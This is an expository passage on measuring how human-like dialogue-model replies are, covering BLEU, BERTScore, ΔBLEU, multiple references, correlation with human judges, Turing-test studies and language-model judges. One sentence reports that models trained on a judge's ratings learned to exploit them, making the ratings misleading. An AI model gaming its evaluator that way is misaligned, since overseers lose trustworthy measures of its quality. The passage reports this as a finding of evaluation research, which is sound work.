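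The human level also varies a lot from one human text to another. In one dataset with 11 human summaries for each of 100 news articles, the best and worst human scores for the same article differed by about 35 points on average on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, while the outputs of all the summarisation systems differed by less than 20. A human level based on one held-out reply per context is therefore reliable only over many contexts, and evaluators should report it with a confidence interval, which they can estimate by resampling contexts.

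With both levels in hand, an evaluator can place a model between them:

relative score = (model − chance level) / (human level − chance level)

Suppose a model has a BLEU-2 of 11, with a chance level of 8 and a human level of 12. Its relative score is 0.75, which is three-quarters of the distance from mismatched replies to another person's reply. A score of 1 means that the model's replies are as close to the references as a person's. The formula fails when the chance and human levels are equal, as they are for the phone listeners. A second listener would match the first only 38% of the time, which is also the chance level for human replies, so matching the reference does not show how well anyone followed the conversation.

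Values above 1 are possible, and they are not a sign that the model is more human than people.

### DialoGPT: models that score above people

The best-known case is DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested the model on data from the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-7), a research competition. The 2,208 test contexts came from Reddit threads with at least six replies. For each context, one reply was scored to give the human level and five others served as references. Figures in the table are percentages, except NIST and length.

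| Replies | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | NIST | Distinct-2 | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalityChat, an older Microsoft chatbot | 10.44 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 16.4 | 8.2 |
| DialoGPT, 345 million parameters | 14.16 | 2.31 | 2.82 | 39.7 | 16.9 |
| The same model with beam search | 19.18 | 6.05 | 2.97 | 51.0 | 14.2 |
| Held-out human replies | 12.35 | 3.13 | 2.65 | 67.0 | 18.8 |

With beam search, DialoGPT got almost twice the human BLEU-4, but people's replies were much more varied. The gap in distinct-2 probably understates the difference in variety, because distinct-n falls as text gets longer and people wrote the longest replies.

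Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain this result by the one-to-many problem, rather than concluding that the model was more realistic than people. People who hear about a burglary can reply in many ways, and some choose unusual replies. A model trained to find the likeliest reply tends to produce one near the centre of the possible replies, which is closer to most of the references than another person's reply is.

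Suppose replies are points scattered around a centre, at an average squared distance s from it. The average squared distance between two independently drawn replies is then 2s, so a reply at the centre is, on average, half as far from the references in squared distance as a human reply is. BLEU is not a distance, but exact matching has the same effect for the phone listeners, where the model that always says "uh-huh" scores 50% and a second listener scores 38%.

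The results suggest, but don't prove, that the model's advantage came from typical phrasing. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply, raised BLEU-4 from below the human level to well above it. On a second test, with 6,000 Reddit contexts, the beam-search model again scored higher than people on BLEU-4 (7.92 against 7.48). People scored higher on NIST (4.25 against 3.5), as expected, because NIST gives less credit for common words. On DSTC-7, however, the model scored higher on NIST too.

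Human judges preferred other replies when Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed them pairs of replies to 2,000 contexts from the second test and asked which was more likely to come from a person. Three judges saw each pair. One version of the model generated 16 candidates and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the context, a method that penalises bland replies.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
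|---|---|---|
| Version that penalises bland replies, against people | 50% | 46% |
| People, against plain DialoGPT | 50% | 45% |
| Plain DialoGPT, against DialoGPT with beam search | 54% | 40% |

The version that penalises bland replies had the lowest BLEU-4 of the four (3.94) but did best with the judges, while beam search had the highest BLEU-4 and did worst. People may not have come first partly because some of the real replies were odd or relied on internet jokes, and one judge complained that a popular meme did not sound human. The models are old, but the argument about typical replies applies to any system that favours its most probable output.

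If a score above the human level is a warning, the human level is the sensible target, but a model can match it on one metric by coincidence. Whitammer and colleagues used this target when they reran the DSTC-7 test with a smaller DialoGPT. With beam search, the model's BLEU-4 was 3.23, almost the same as the 3.13 for people, but its replies averaged 5.8 words against 18.7 for people, and its NIST score was 0.02 against 2.65.

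Being close to the human level on several scores is better evidence of human-likeness, but still not conclusive. Whitammer and colleagues also tested two strengths of a decoding method that increases the influence of earlier turns. The stronger setting came closest to the human scores on NIST, distinct-2 and length, but its replies were more often ungrammatical and contained invented words.

### Maximum or mean over references

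With several references, an evaluator has to combine the comparisons into one score. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if any reference contains it. For BERTScore and most other measures, evaluators usually score the reply against each reference separately and take the maximum or the mean.

Suppose ten people receive an invitation, eight accept and two decline, and a model declines in the same words as the two. Taking the maximum score across the ten replies gives the model full marks, because somebody said the same thing. Taking the mean gives it little more than 20% of full marks, because most people said something else. The maximum is therefore better for judging whether anyone would have given the reply, and the mean for judging how typical it is. When a model happens to be close to one person, the mean favours replies near the centre even more strongly than a single reference does.

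Taking the maximum over references raises the chance level. In RECOM, the chance level on BLEU-1 for Mistral's answers was about 17 under the maximum and 6 under the mean. The maximum also reduces the advantage of typical replies, but doesn't remove it. With five listeners as references and the maximum rule, a sixth listener's reply matches a reference 87% of the time, while a model that always outputs "uh-huh" matches one 97% of the time. People can therefore score lower than a model even with five references, as they did on DSTC-7.

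*References Matter* tested how often the ranking of summarization systems changes with the choice of references. ROUGE rankings were more stable when scores were averaged over the references than when the maximum score was used. On one dataset, ROUGE with the maximum needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one.

### What extra references add

Extra references help most where a single reference is least reliable. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues asked crowd workers to write four more replies for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog. With only the original reply as reference, human replies scored 5.1 on BLEU-2, lower than three of the four models tested, and the best model scored 6.6. With several references, human replies scored 16.4 and the best model scored 10.6.

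Part of that jump may come from how they collected the replies. One worker wrote all four for a context, including the human reply under test, so that reply probably shared some habits of wording with the references. In the DSTC-7 threads, by contrast, the replies were separate Reddit comments. However, one model stayed slightly ahead of people on two scores based on word embeddings.

Gupta and colleagues also had people rate 500 replies, 400 from models and 100 from people. Increasing the number of references from one to five raised the Spearman correlation with these ratings from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.03 to 0.22 for BLEU-4, which is still weak. The correlation rose quickly up to three to five references and stopped improving at around eight.

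A set of references also gives a better way to measure multi-response diversity. The evaluator generates several replies to a context, finds the best match among them for each human reference, and averages:

coverage = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ d(yᵢ, rⱼ)

Here r₁ to r_M are the references, the yᵢ are the model's replies, and d is a score such as BLEU-2. A model gets high coverage only if its replies are both suitable and different from one another. Coverage with BLEU-2 had a correlation of 0.21 with people's ratings of how varied the suitable replies in a set were. Distinct-2 had a correlation of −0.13, so sets with more varied wording tended to get slightly lower ratings.

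### Rating the references: ΔBLEU

Treating every reference as equally good causes trouble when some are poor. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015), in *ΔBLEU*, addressed this by giving each reference a weight w between −1 and +1 according to human ratings. A match with a good reference adds to the score, and a match with a bad one subtracts from it. The precision for n-grams of length n becomes

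pₙ = Σ (highest w among references containing the n-gram × clipped matches) / Σ (highest w among all references × occurrences in the reply)

where the sums run over the n-grams in all the generated replies. The rest of the formula is the same as for BLEU, and if every weight is 1 the two scores are identical.

Suppose the references for a report of a burglary are "when was the break in" (0.8), "was anything stolen" (0.6) and "i love that song" (−0.2), and the model writes "was that today". The word "was" scores 0.8, "that" scores −0.2 and "today" scores 0, so the numerator is 0.6. The denominator is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so p₁ is 0.25. In ordinary BLEU, two of the three words would match, giving 0.67.

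Galley and colleagues searched 29 million Twitter exchanges to find references without paying writers. For each of 2,114 test messages, they retrieved 15 replies from exchanges similar to the original one and added a copy of the message itself. Five people rated each candidate. The table shows the Spearman correlation between scores for groups of 100 replies and separate human ratings of seven systems.

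| References | BLEU-2 | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The original reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Well-rated replies (weight of 0.6 or more) | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All replies | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding poor references lowered BLEU's agreement with human judgments but raised ΔBLEU's, because ΔBLEU can penalize matches with them. Most of the gain came from references with low positive weights, since few had negative weights. However, the retrieval selected replies similar to the original, so the set contains many variations on one answer and probably few of the very different replies that make up the one-to-many problem.

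The weights in ΔBLEU seem to matter a lot. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, gave suitable replies a weight of 1 and replies from other contexts a weight of −1, with no ratings in between. With these weights, ΔBLEU did worse than ordinary BLEU-2.

Sai and colleagues tested the human level and the chance level together. They used 19,071 contexts from DailyDialog, each with five new human replies. In the test portion, they scored each reply against the other four, did the same with replies taken from the wrong contexts, and measured how often a cut-off on the score correctly separated the two kinds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

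| Score | One reference | Four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 58.1% | 68.7% |
| BLEU-4 | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| BERTScore (maximum) | 63.7% | 68.6% |
| ΔBLEU | – | 64.9% |

Even with four references, the best of these scores was wrong almost a third of the time when used to tell suitable human replies from random ones. Averages over thousands of replies can still differ clearly, so this error rate matters most when BLEU or BERTScore is used to judge single replies. The choice between the maximum and the mean made little difference here, as BERTScore's accuracy was 68.6% with the maximum and 69.1% with the mean.

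### The cost of covering the replies

No set of references contains every suitable reply, and each addition costs money. Gupta and colleagues needed nearly 27,000 new replies for 1,000 test dialogues. For the ΔBLEU test set, Galley and colleagues collected roughly 170,000 ratings of candidate references, more than the 126,000 they collected to rate the systems themselves. This expense makes sense only if researchers reuse the references to evaluate many systems.

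Gupta and colleagues suggest spending more of the budget for collecting references on some dialogue contexts than on others. "Would you like to dance?" has fewer likely answers than "What did you do yesterday?", so it needs fewer references.

Language models can write references cheaply. *DRE* (2025), a study of dialogue evaluation, used GPT-4 to write suitable replies for two corpora that had only one human reply per context. That may be acceptable for testing whether a reply makes sense, but it undermines a test of human-likeness, because the score measures closeness to GPT-4. *References Matter* adds that model-written texts vary less than human ones, so they probably cover less of the range of human replies.

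Instructions to human writers can also distort the references. Sai and colleagues told their writers to avoid short, generic replies such as "Okay" and "Sure" and to write at least eight to ten words. This makes sense for testing whether a metric recognises a meaningful reply, but if a model generates "okay" where most people would say it, no reference will match.

It is also uncertain whether extra references still improve agreement with judges for current models. *References Matter* tested this on summaries. Adding references increased agreement with human ratings for systems from 2017 to 2019, but agreement stayed the same or fell slightly for four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The judges rated the language models' summaries about as highly as the human ones, so similarity to a human text no longer indicated higher quality. The comparison covers only 48 documents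 and may not apply to dialogue, but all the evidence that extra references help in dialogue comes from models built before 2020.

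## Checking the scores against human judges

A score may rank replies differently than people do, even when an evaluator has computed it correctly and compared it with chance and human levels. Researchers check this by collecting human ratings of the same replies and measuring how closely the score agrees with them. The ratings usually measure how good a reply is rather than how human it sounds.

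### Correlation and agreement

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect replies to the same contexts from several sources, such as two or three models and a person.
2. Show each reply with its context to several judges, without naming the source, and ask for a rating, often from 1 to 5.
3. Average the ratings for each reply.
4. Compute the automatic score for each reply and correlate it with the average rating.
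5. Measure how well the judges agree with each other, and compare the two results.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the score of reply i, yᵢ is its average rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all replies. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only whether the two orders agree. If no replies tie, it simplifies to

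ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of replies and dᵢ is the difference between a reply's rank by score and its rank by rating. Both correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

A correlation is easier to interpret as the share of reply pairs that the score ranks in the same order as the judges. If scores and ratings both follow bell curves, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 means that the score matches the judges' order on about 62% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and a correlation of 0.95 means that it matches on about 90%.

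Judges also disagree with each other, and a score cannot be expected to match ratings that are mostly noise. Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges give the same rating, with an allowance for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 70% of replies and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.5. Another method splits the judges into two halves and correlates the halves' average ratings.

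Noise in the ratings limits how well even a perfectly accurate score can correlate with them. Suppose each judge's rating is the reply's true quality plus an independent error. If two judges' ratings correlate at 0.5, a score that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with either judge's ratings at √0.5, or about 0.71.

### Single replies and whole systems

In a *reply-level* correlation, each point is one reply. In a *system-level* correlation, each point is one model, with its average score and average rating. System-level results are closer to what most evaluators want to know, which is whether one model is better than another. Averaging over many replies also removes most of the random error in a score, but not errors that affect all of a model's replies in the same way, such as the effect of length on BERTScore precision.

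The weakness of system-level correlations is that they usually rest on very few points. With two systems, the correlation is always +1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points. For two systems trained on DailyDialog, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) reports a correlation with human ratings of +1 for BLEU-4 and −1 for BERTScore. This means only that the better-rated system had the higher BLEU-4 score and the lower BERTScore.

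The table shows how large a Pearson correlation has to be before it differs significantly from 0 at the usual 5% level.

| Number of points | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

On four systems trained on PersonaChat, a corpus in which each speaker plays an assigned character, BLEU-4 had a system-level correlation of 0.84 with human judgments. With only four systems, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.63 to almost 1. Testing many scores also makes it more likely that at least one will agree with the judges by chance. Four systems can be ranked in 24 different orders, so a worthless score has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly. Someone who tests 23 worthless and unrelated scores should expect about one exact match.

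One very bad system can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose five systems have the following scores and ratings:

| System | Score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.9 |
| B | 11 | 3.8 |
| C | 12 | 3.7 |
| D | 13 | 3.6 |
| E | 2 | 1.5 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.93, which is significant even with five points. But the score ranks the four good systems in the reverse of the human order, and the Spearman correlation is 0. The Pearson correlation is high only because the score separates E from the other four, which is easy to do without it.

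### BLEU on Twitter and Ubuntu conversations

Liu and colleagues ran the best-known reply-level test in 2016. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of chats in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Each context came with five replies: one chosen at random from elsewhere in the test set, two picked from existing replies by retrieval models, one generated by a neural network, and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate and sensible each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two of the 25 volunteers because they agreed too little with the rest. The median kappa between pairs of judges was about 0.55.

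The table shows Spearman correlations with the average rating, over 100 replies per corpus.

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the judges against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

BLEU-2 did best on Twitter, and no metric had a significant correlation on Ubuntu. The judges agreed so well that noise in their ratings cannot explain the low figures. The 0.95 compares averages of 11 or 12 people, however, and single judges are much less consistent. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges from the correlation r between single judges:

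reliability = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Working backwards from 0.95, two single judges would have correlated at about 0.62, which is still far above BLEU.

BLEU-4's Spearman correlation of 0.34 overstates its agreement with the human judges. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 above one billionth, so the ranking came almost entirely from the tiny values that smoothing puts in place of zeros. These values still depend on matching words and bigrams, which made BLEU-4 a noisier version of BLEU-2. BLEU-4's Pearson correlation, which uses the actual values instead of ranks, was 0.14, compared with 0.39 for BLEU-2. Part of BLEU-2's agreement with the judges came from tokens with little meaning, since removing punctuation and common function words lowered its Spearman correlation to 0.20.

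The study also shows that a score can differ clearly between models without measuring their quality. On Ubuntu, one retrieval model scored 0.650 on the average of word embeddings and another scored 0.571, with margins of error of only 0.003. Judged by these figures alone, the first model is clearly better, but the score had no significant relation to the judges' ratings.

Individual replies suggest why the scores and human ratings disagree. On Twitter, someone wrote that they had never felt sadder, then thanked a friend for caring. The reply "i'm just so happy for you" got high embedding scores but low human ratings, probably because "happy" is close to "welcome" in the real reply. In another conversation, "makes sense. thanks!" got low scores but high ratings because the real reply gave thanks in different words.

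The study used only 100 replies, so its correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for BLEU-2 on Twitter runs from about 0.17 to 0.52, and the true correlation for BLEU-4 on Ubuntu could be as high as 0.3. People wrote four of the five replies in each set, including the retrieved ones, so the study mostly tests how the metrics score human sentences that fit their contexts to varying degrees. It also evaluates BLEU on single replies, not over a whole test set.

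### BLEU and BERTScore on larger sets of ratings

Yeh and colleagues tested 23 metrics on ten sets of rated dialogue. Only six include the references that BLEU and BERTScore need. In these six, people rated the overall quality of each reply given the conversation before it. The table shows reply-level Spearman correlations, and an asterisk marks those that are not significant.

| Set of ratings | Replies | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Best metric tested |
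|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | 300 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | 240 | 0.09* | 0.12* | 0.52 |
| ConvAI2 | 600 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| DailyDialog | 300 | 0.18 | 0.10* | 0.36 |
| EmpatheticDialogue | 300 | 0.00* | 0.03* | 0.40 |
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 40,000 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

BERTScore beat BLEU-4 on five of the six sets, usually by a small margin, and was the best metric on DSTC6. On the other five sets, metrics that use no reference did best. These metrics use neural networks trained largely to recognise whether a reply follows from its context. Each tended to do best on data similar to its training data, or on the data its makers used when they introduced it, so a good correlation on one corpus is weak evidence of a good correlation on another.

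Yeh and colleagues suggest that overlap scores do better on replies from simple models, which are often plainly irrelevant and so share few words with the reference. BLEU-4 did worse on average on the ConvAI2, DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogue sets, whose replies came from stronger models, including DialoGPT in one set. PersonaChat doesn't fit this explanation, because its replies also came from simple models and BLEU-4 reached only 0.09. If the explanation is right, overlap scores should be even less useful for current models, which rarely write irrelevant replies.

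DSTC6 also provides the best system-level test of the two scores. Yeh and colleagues report 11 systems, but the correlations they mark as significant are consistent with about 20. BLEU-4 had almost no correlation with the systems' average ratings (Pearson −0.06, Spearman 0.05), even after averaging over thousands of replies. BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.27, which is not significant. This gap could mean that BERTScore separated a few very poor systems from the rest but did not rank the others well.

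They also tested FBD, which, like MAUVE, measures the distance between the distributions of generated and human conversations. Greater distance should go with lower ratings, so a good result is a negative correlation. The system-level correlation was −0.67 on data from the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge and −0.48 on DSTC6, but +0.92 on the five TopicalChat systems. Closer distributions therefore went with higher ratings on the two larger groups of systems, but not strongly enough to rank individual models.

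Neither study includes perplexity or distinct-n. Liu and colleagues excluded perplexity because evaluators don't compute it for individual replies and cannot compute it for retrieval models. Yeh and colleagues could not compute it because they lacked access to the models that wrote the replies.

### Low overlap says little about a reply

Word overlap with the reference seems to identify some good replies but miss many others. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) selected model replies from DailyDialog and PersonaChat, 200 with the highest BLEU-1 scores and 600 with scores below 0.2. Three annotators rated them for appropriateness and coherence. All 200 high-overlap replies counted as good (4 or 5 out of 5), but so did 400 of the 600 low-overlap ones.

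The round numbers suggest that the researchers balanced the second group, so two-thirds may not be the natural share of good replies. Even so, a low BLEU-1 score does not mean a reply is bad. Most replies in a test set of ordinary conversation have low overlap with the reference, so BLEU is of little use for judging them.

### Recent systems

Newer studies mostly point the same way, but they are small, and some have no human ratings at all.

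Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, re-examined LAPDOG, a chatbot that plays a character and retrieves short stories to make the character richer. Its makers had reported that it got better overlap scores than the same model without stories. Zhang and Traum found that the original code dropped turns from the conversations and assigned some to the wrong speaker. When they retrained both models on the full conversations, LAPDOG had a lower BLEU score than the model without stories (6.56 against 8.03).

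Two people, one of them Traum, then rated the replies to 20 test dialogues for overall quality, from 1 to 5. The Pearson correlation between BLEU and the ratings of generated replies, averaged over the two models, was 0.15 for one rater and 0.02 for the other. The raters' agreement on these replies averaged 0.54, so a perfect metric could have reached a correlation of about 0.74. But each correlation is based on only 20 replies, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily produce a result near 0.

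BERTScore correlated more strongly with human ratings for conversational analytics agents, which answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation, than on any of the chat datasets. In *LEXARA-RF* (Palani and Setlur, 2026), two trained practitioners rated 120 responses from eight language models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude. They scored each response from 0 to 100 on qualities such as whether the chart showed the right values and whether the explanation was clear. The correlation with these ratings was 0.18 for BLEU and 0.46 for BERTScore. BERTScore may have done better here because the data determine much of what a correct explanation must contain, whereas casual conversation has no such constraint.

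In *When Metrics Disagree*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared BLEU scores for clinical dialogue with ratings by GPT-4 instead of people. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 5,000 exchanges between patients and doctors, and its BLEU on 84 exchanges rose significantly, from 0.003 to 0.022. GPT-4 then rated replies to 20 queries for accuracy, detail, helpfulness and relevance, and gave the original model slightly higher marks on all four. None of these differences was significant, so the test shows weaker disagreement than the title suggests. ChatGPT had written the training exchanges, so BLEU probably rose because the model learned ChatGPT's phrasing, not how doctors talk.

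The evidence for multi-party talk is a single example from *MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which a group solves a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. One participant suggests turning all the odd and even numbers. The model's next turn is sensible, naming two cards and giving a reason for each, but its BLEU-4 against the real next turn, "hm why the odd numbers", is 0.006. The example illustrates the one-to-many problem, but nobody rated the replies, so it provides no correlation with human judgment.

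### A good reply and a human-sounding reply

In all the studies with human ratings above, judges rated how good or suitable a reply was and were not asked whether a person had written it. "hm why the odd numbers" might get a low mark for quality, since it adds nothing to the solution, but few readers would think a machine wrote it. In Zhang and Traum's study, real human replies averaged 3.85 out of 5, so a model whose replies all earned a 5 would be unlike people because it scored higher than they do.

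Two older studies came closer to testing whether the scores track human-likeness. The DialoGPT judges chose the reply that seemed more likely to come from a person, and they preferred versions with lower BLEU-4 scores, but the comparison covers only a few versions of one model. The Meena study links perplexity to human-likeness only indirectly, through ratings of sensibleness and specificity.

### Turing tests and HAL

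A Turing test directly measures whether a judge can tell a person from a machine. In the three-party version that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, an interrogator chats with one human and one AI, then decides which is the human. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) report in *HAL* that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Llama-3.1-405B in about half. Kang and colleagues objected that a rate of 70% means the judges could tell the two apart, and the same objection applies to GPT-4.5's 73%.

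Hasan and colleagues used the transcripts to find out what separates human conversation from AI conversation. They kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. In these games the interrogators had been right 54.6% of the time, only just better than chance. The method then has four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads both conversations in each game, guesses which partner is human, and writes three to five reasons. This produced 2,735 reasons.
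2. A clustering program groups similar reasons, and a language model condenses the groups into 32 traits, such as keeping replies brief and casual.
3. GPT-5 rates every conversation from 1 to 5 on each trait, using only the partner's messages.
4. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, finds a weight for each trait that best predicts whether the partner was human.

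The final score uses the 16 traits with the largest weights:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₆a₁₆ + b

where aᵢ is the rating on trait i, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. A higher score means more human-like. The score identified the partner correctly in 77% of conversations, but this figure is probably somewhat too high because the traits came from the same games. On 146 medical conversations from another study, half of them with GPT-3.5 playing the patient, it gave a human conversation a higher value than an AI one about 91% of the time.

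Brevity had by far the largest weight (1.37). The next largest positive weights were for small typos and uneven punctuation (0.71) and lowercase typing (0.47). Some traits that sound human had negative weights, including natural, idiomatic phrasing (−0.73). Each weight depends on which other traits are in the formula, so a negative weight doesn't mean that people lack the trait. The list also reflects typed chat. Hedging and hesitation, one of the original 32 traits, wasn't in the final 16 but might matter more in transcribed speech.

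These weights are a reason to be careful about lowercasing text and stripping its punctuation before computing BLEU, because these steps remove two of the clearest signs of a human writer.

The score's weights are based on which speakers were really human, not on which ones the interrogators believed were human, so the score does not directly measure judged human-likeness. Hasan and colleagues tested that separately by training Qwen2.5-14B to favor conversations with higher scores. Playing doctors, 69 people chatted with pairs of simulated patients and chose the more human-like one. Across 326 comparisons, the trained model won 61.8% of those it appeared in, the original model 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. The gain from training is about as large as its margin of error, so a real improvement is likely but not certain. Of the 55 participants who explained their choices, 22 mentioned brevity,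 17 excessive politeness or formality, and 11 imperfections such as filler words.

Hasan and colleagues did not compute BLEU, BERTScore, perplexity, diversity or word frequency, so their study doesn't show whether these scores would agree with human judges' choices. Their participants' comments give some reason to expect that filler rates would help predict those choices. Transcripts from Turing tests would allow a direct check of three of the scores, because an evaluator could compute filler rates, distinct-n and perplexity for both partners in each game and see which measure best predicts the interrogator's choice. BLEU and BERTScore would be harder to test this way because the interrogator holds a separate conversation with each partner, so the human's turns are not replies to the context that the AI was given.

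### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a language model to rate replies instead of computing overlap. Unlike BLEU or BERTScore, the model uses the context and needs no reference. In the RECOM study of Reddit answers, language-model ratings separated real answers from shuffled ones much more clearly than BERTScore did.

Language models used as judges also agree with people better than overlap scores do. Zhang and Traum had OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rate the same 20 dialogues. The table shows average Pearson correlations for the quality ratings, including those of real human replies.

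| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 | 0.44 | – |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

The models agreed with the two people about as well as the people agreed with each other, but the people often disagreed, so this was an easy standard to meet. Zhang and Traum overstate the result when they conclude that the models and people align closely. The correlations are moderate, and with 20 dialogues the test could not have detected a fairly large difference between human and model judges.

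Automatic scores agree less with human judges when the quality being scored is a matter of interpretation. In Palani and Setlur's study, measures that recomputed the chart's values from the data correlated with expert ratings at 0.68 to 0.74. Measures in which a language model judged insight or coherence correlated at only 0.42 to 0.52, about the same as BERTScore's 0.46. Gandhi and colleagues had similar trouble with style, and when they trained models on a judge's ratings, the models learned to exploit the ratings, which became badly misleading.

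Judges can also prefer replies that are less human. In the card puzzle, G-Eval, a method that prompts GPT-4 to score text, gave the generated turn 2.7 for engagement and the real one 1.0. Those scores may be fair for engagement, but an evaluator who used them to measure human-likeness would wrongly conclude that the generated turn was more human-like than the real one.

Hasan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of weakness. They asked language models to pick the human in the same 557 games, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

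| Judge | Picks the human directly | With trait ratings and learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.3% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.4% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.7% | 70.6% |

Only GPT-5 did clearly better than the human interrogators. The two GPT-OSS models did significantly worse than chance, regularly mistaking the AI for the person. Yet once regression had set the weights, the same models' ratings of the 32 traits identified the human about 70% to 74% of the time. The models could recognise the features of human conversation but misjudged which ones matter. It is therefore safer to ask a judge about specific features and learn the weights from real human and AI conversations than to ask it which reply sounds human.

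A judge model therefore needs the same validation as BLEU, on the kind of conversation and the question that the evaluator cares about. A correlation with quality ratings does not show that the judge can tell whether a person wrote a reply. The sample also has to be large enough. If the true correlation with human ratings is 0.5, a test on 20 replies will often give anything from 0.1 to 0.8, while a test on 400 will usually give 0.42 to 0.57.

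## Five scores applied to backchannels and fillers

Wang, Lao and colleagues computed a version of each of the five scores on the same generated replies. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning on transcribed conversation teaches a language model to use backchannels and fillers more like people do. They had no human ratings, so their answer rests on the scores and a few printed examples.

### The models and the test

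The researchers generated replies with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B. Their English data combined Switchboard with MapTask, in which one person guides another along a route on a map. Their Japanese data came from BTSJ, a corpus of natural conversations. They had about 150,000 utterances in each language.

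The researchers fine-tuned the models on 80% of the data to predict the next token in transcripts labelled by speaker. They put a marker on each side of every backchannel and filler so that the tokeniser would not match them inside longer words. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning by giving it two turns, one from each speaker, and having it generate the next.

The researchers give the size of the test set as about 4,000 utterances in one place and as the remaining 20% of the data, which would be about 30,000, in another. They also say they chose the test utterances at random. If this divided individual conversations between the training and test sets, a model may have trained on the turns just before and after a test reply, which would make that reply easier to predict.

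The rule on length is also unclear. The researchers constrained each reply to match the length of the real one, but some of their printed examples do not. In one MapTask dialogue, the real reply has five words ("straight down to the giraffes") and fine-tuned LLaMA-3's has 19. In a Switchboard dialogue, the fine-tuned model finished its own turn and then wrote an "uh-huh" for the other speaker. If the counts included such text, the model's score included a backchannel that was not part of its reply.

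The generation test was an addition to the main part of the study, which examined embeddings. The researchers collected the contextual embeddings of each common backchannel and filler, grouped them into clusters, and measured how distinct the clusters were with the silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an embedding's average distance to the others in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. In English, with the neighbouring turns as context, the average score rose after fine-tuning from 0.183 to 0.291 for LLaMA-3 and from 0.157 to 0.292 for Qwen-3. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had learned to distinguish uses of the same word, such as agreement and hesitation. But the clusters could also reflect something simpler, such as the word's position in the turn, and nobody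 labelled the uses to check. Clusters of embeddings also don't show what a model will write.

### The results

The first table gives the English results. The ± figures are presumably 95% bootstrap intervals, which the researchers used for the silhouette scores.

| Score | LLaMA-3 before | LLaMA-3 after | Qwen-3 before | Qwen-3 after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannels and fillers, share of words | 4.29% | 18.61% | 5.33% | 9.19% | 6.68% | 17.43% |
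| Different types | 73 | 83 | 87 | 95 | 68 | 90 |
| Selected-token perplexity | 198 ± 85 | 5.3 ± 1.1 | 202 ± 93 | 91 ± 12 | 159 ± 72 | 7.0 ± 1.5 |
| BERTScore F1 | 78.69 | 79.99 | 76.02 | 79.73 | 79.67 | 79.99 |
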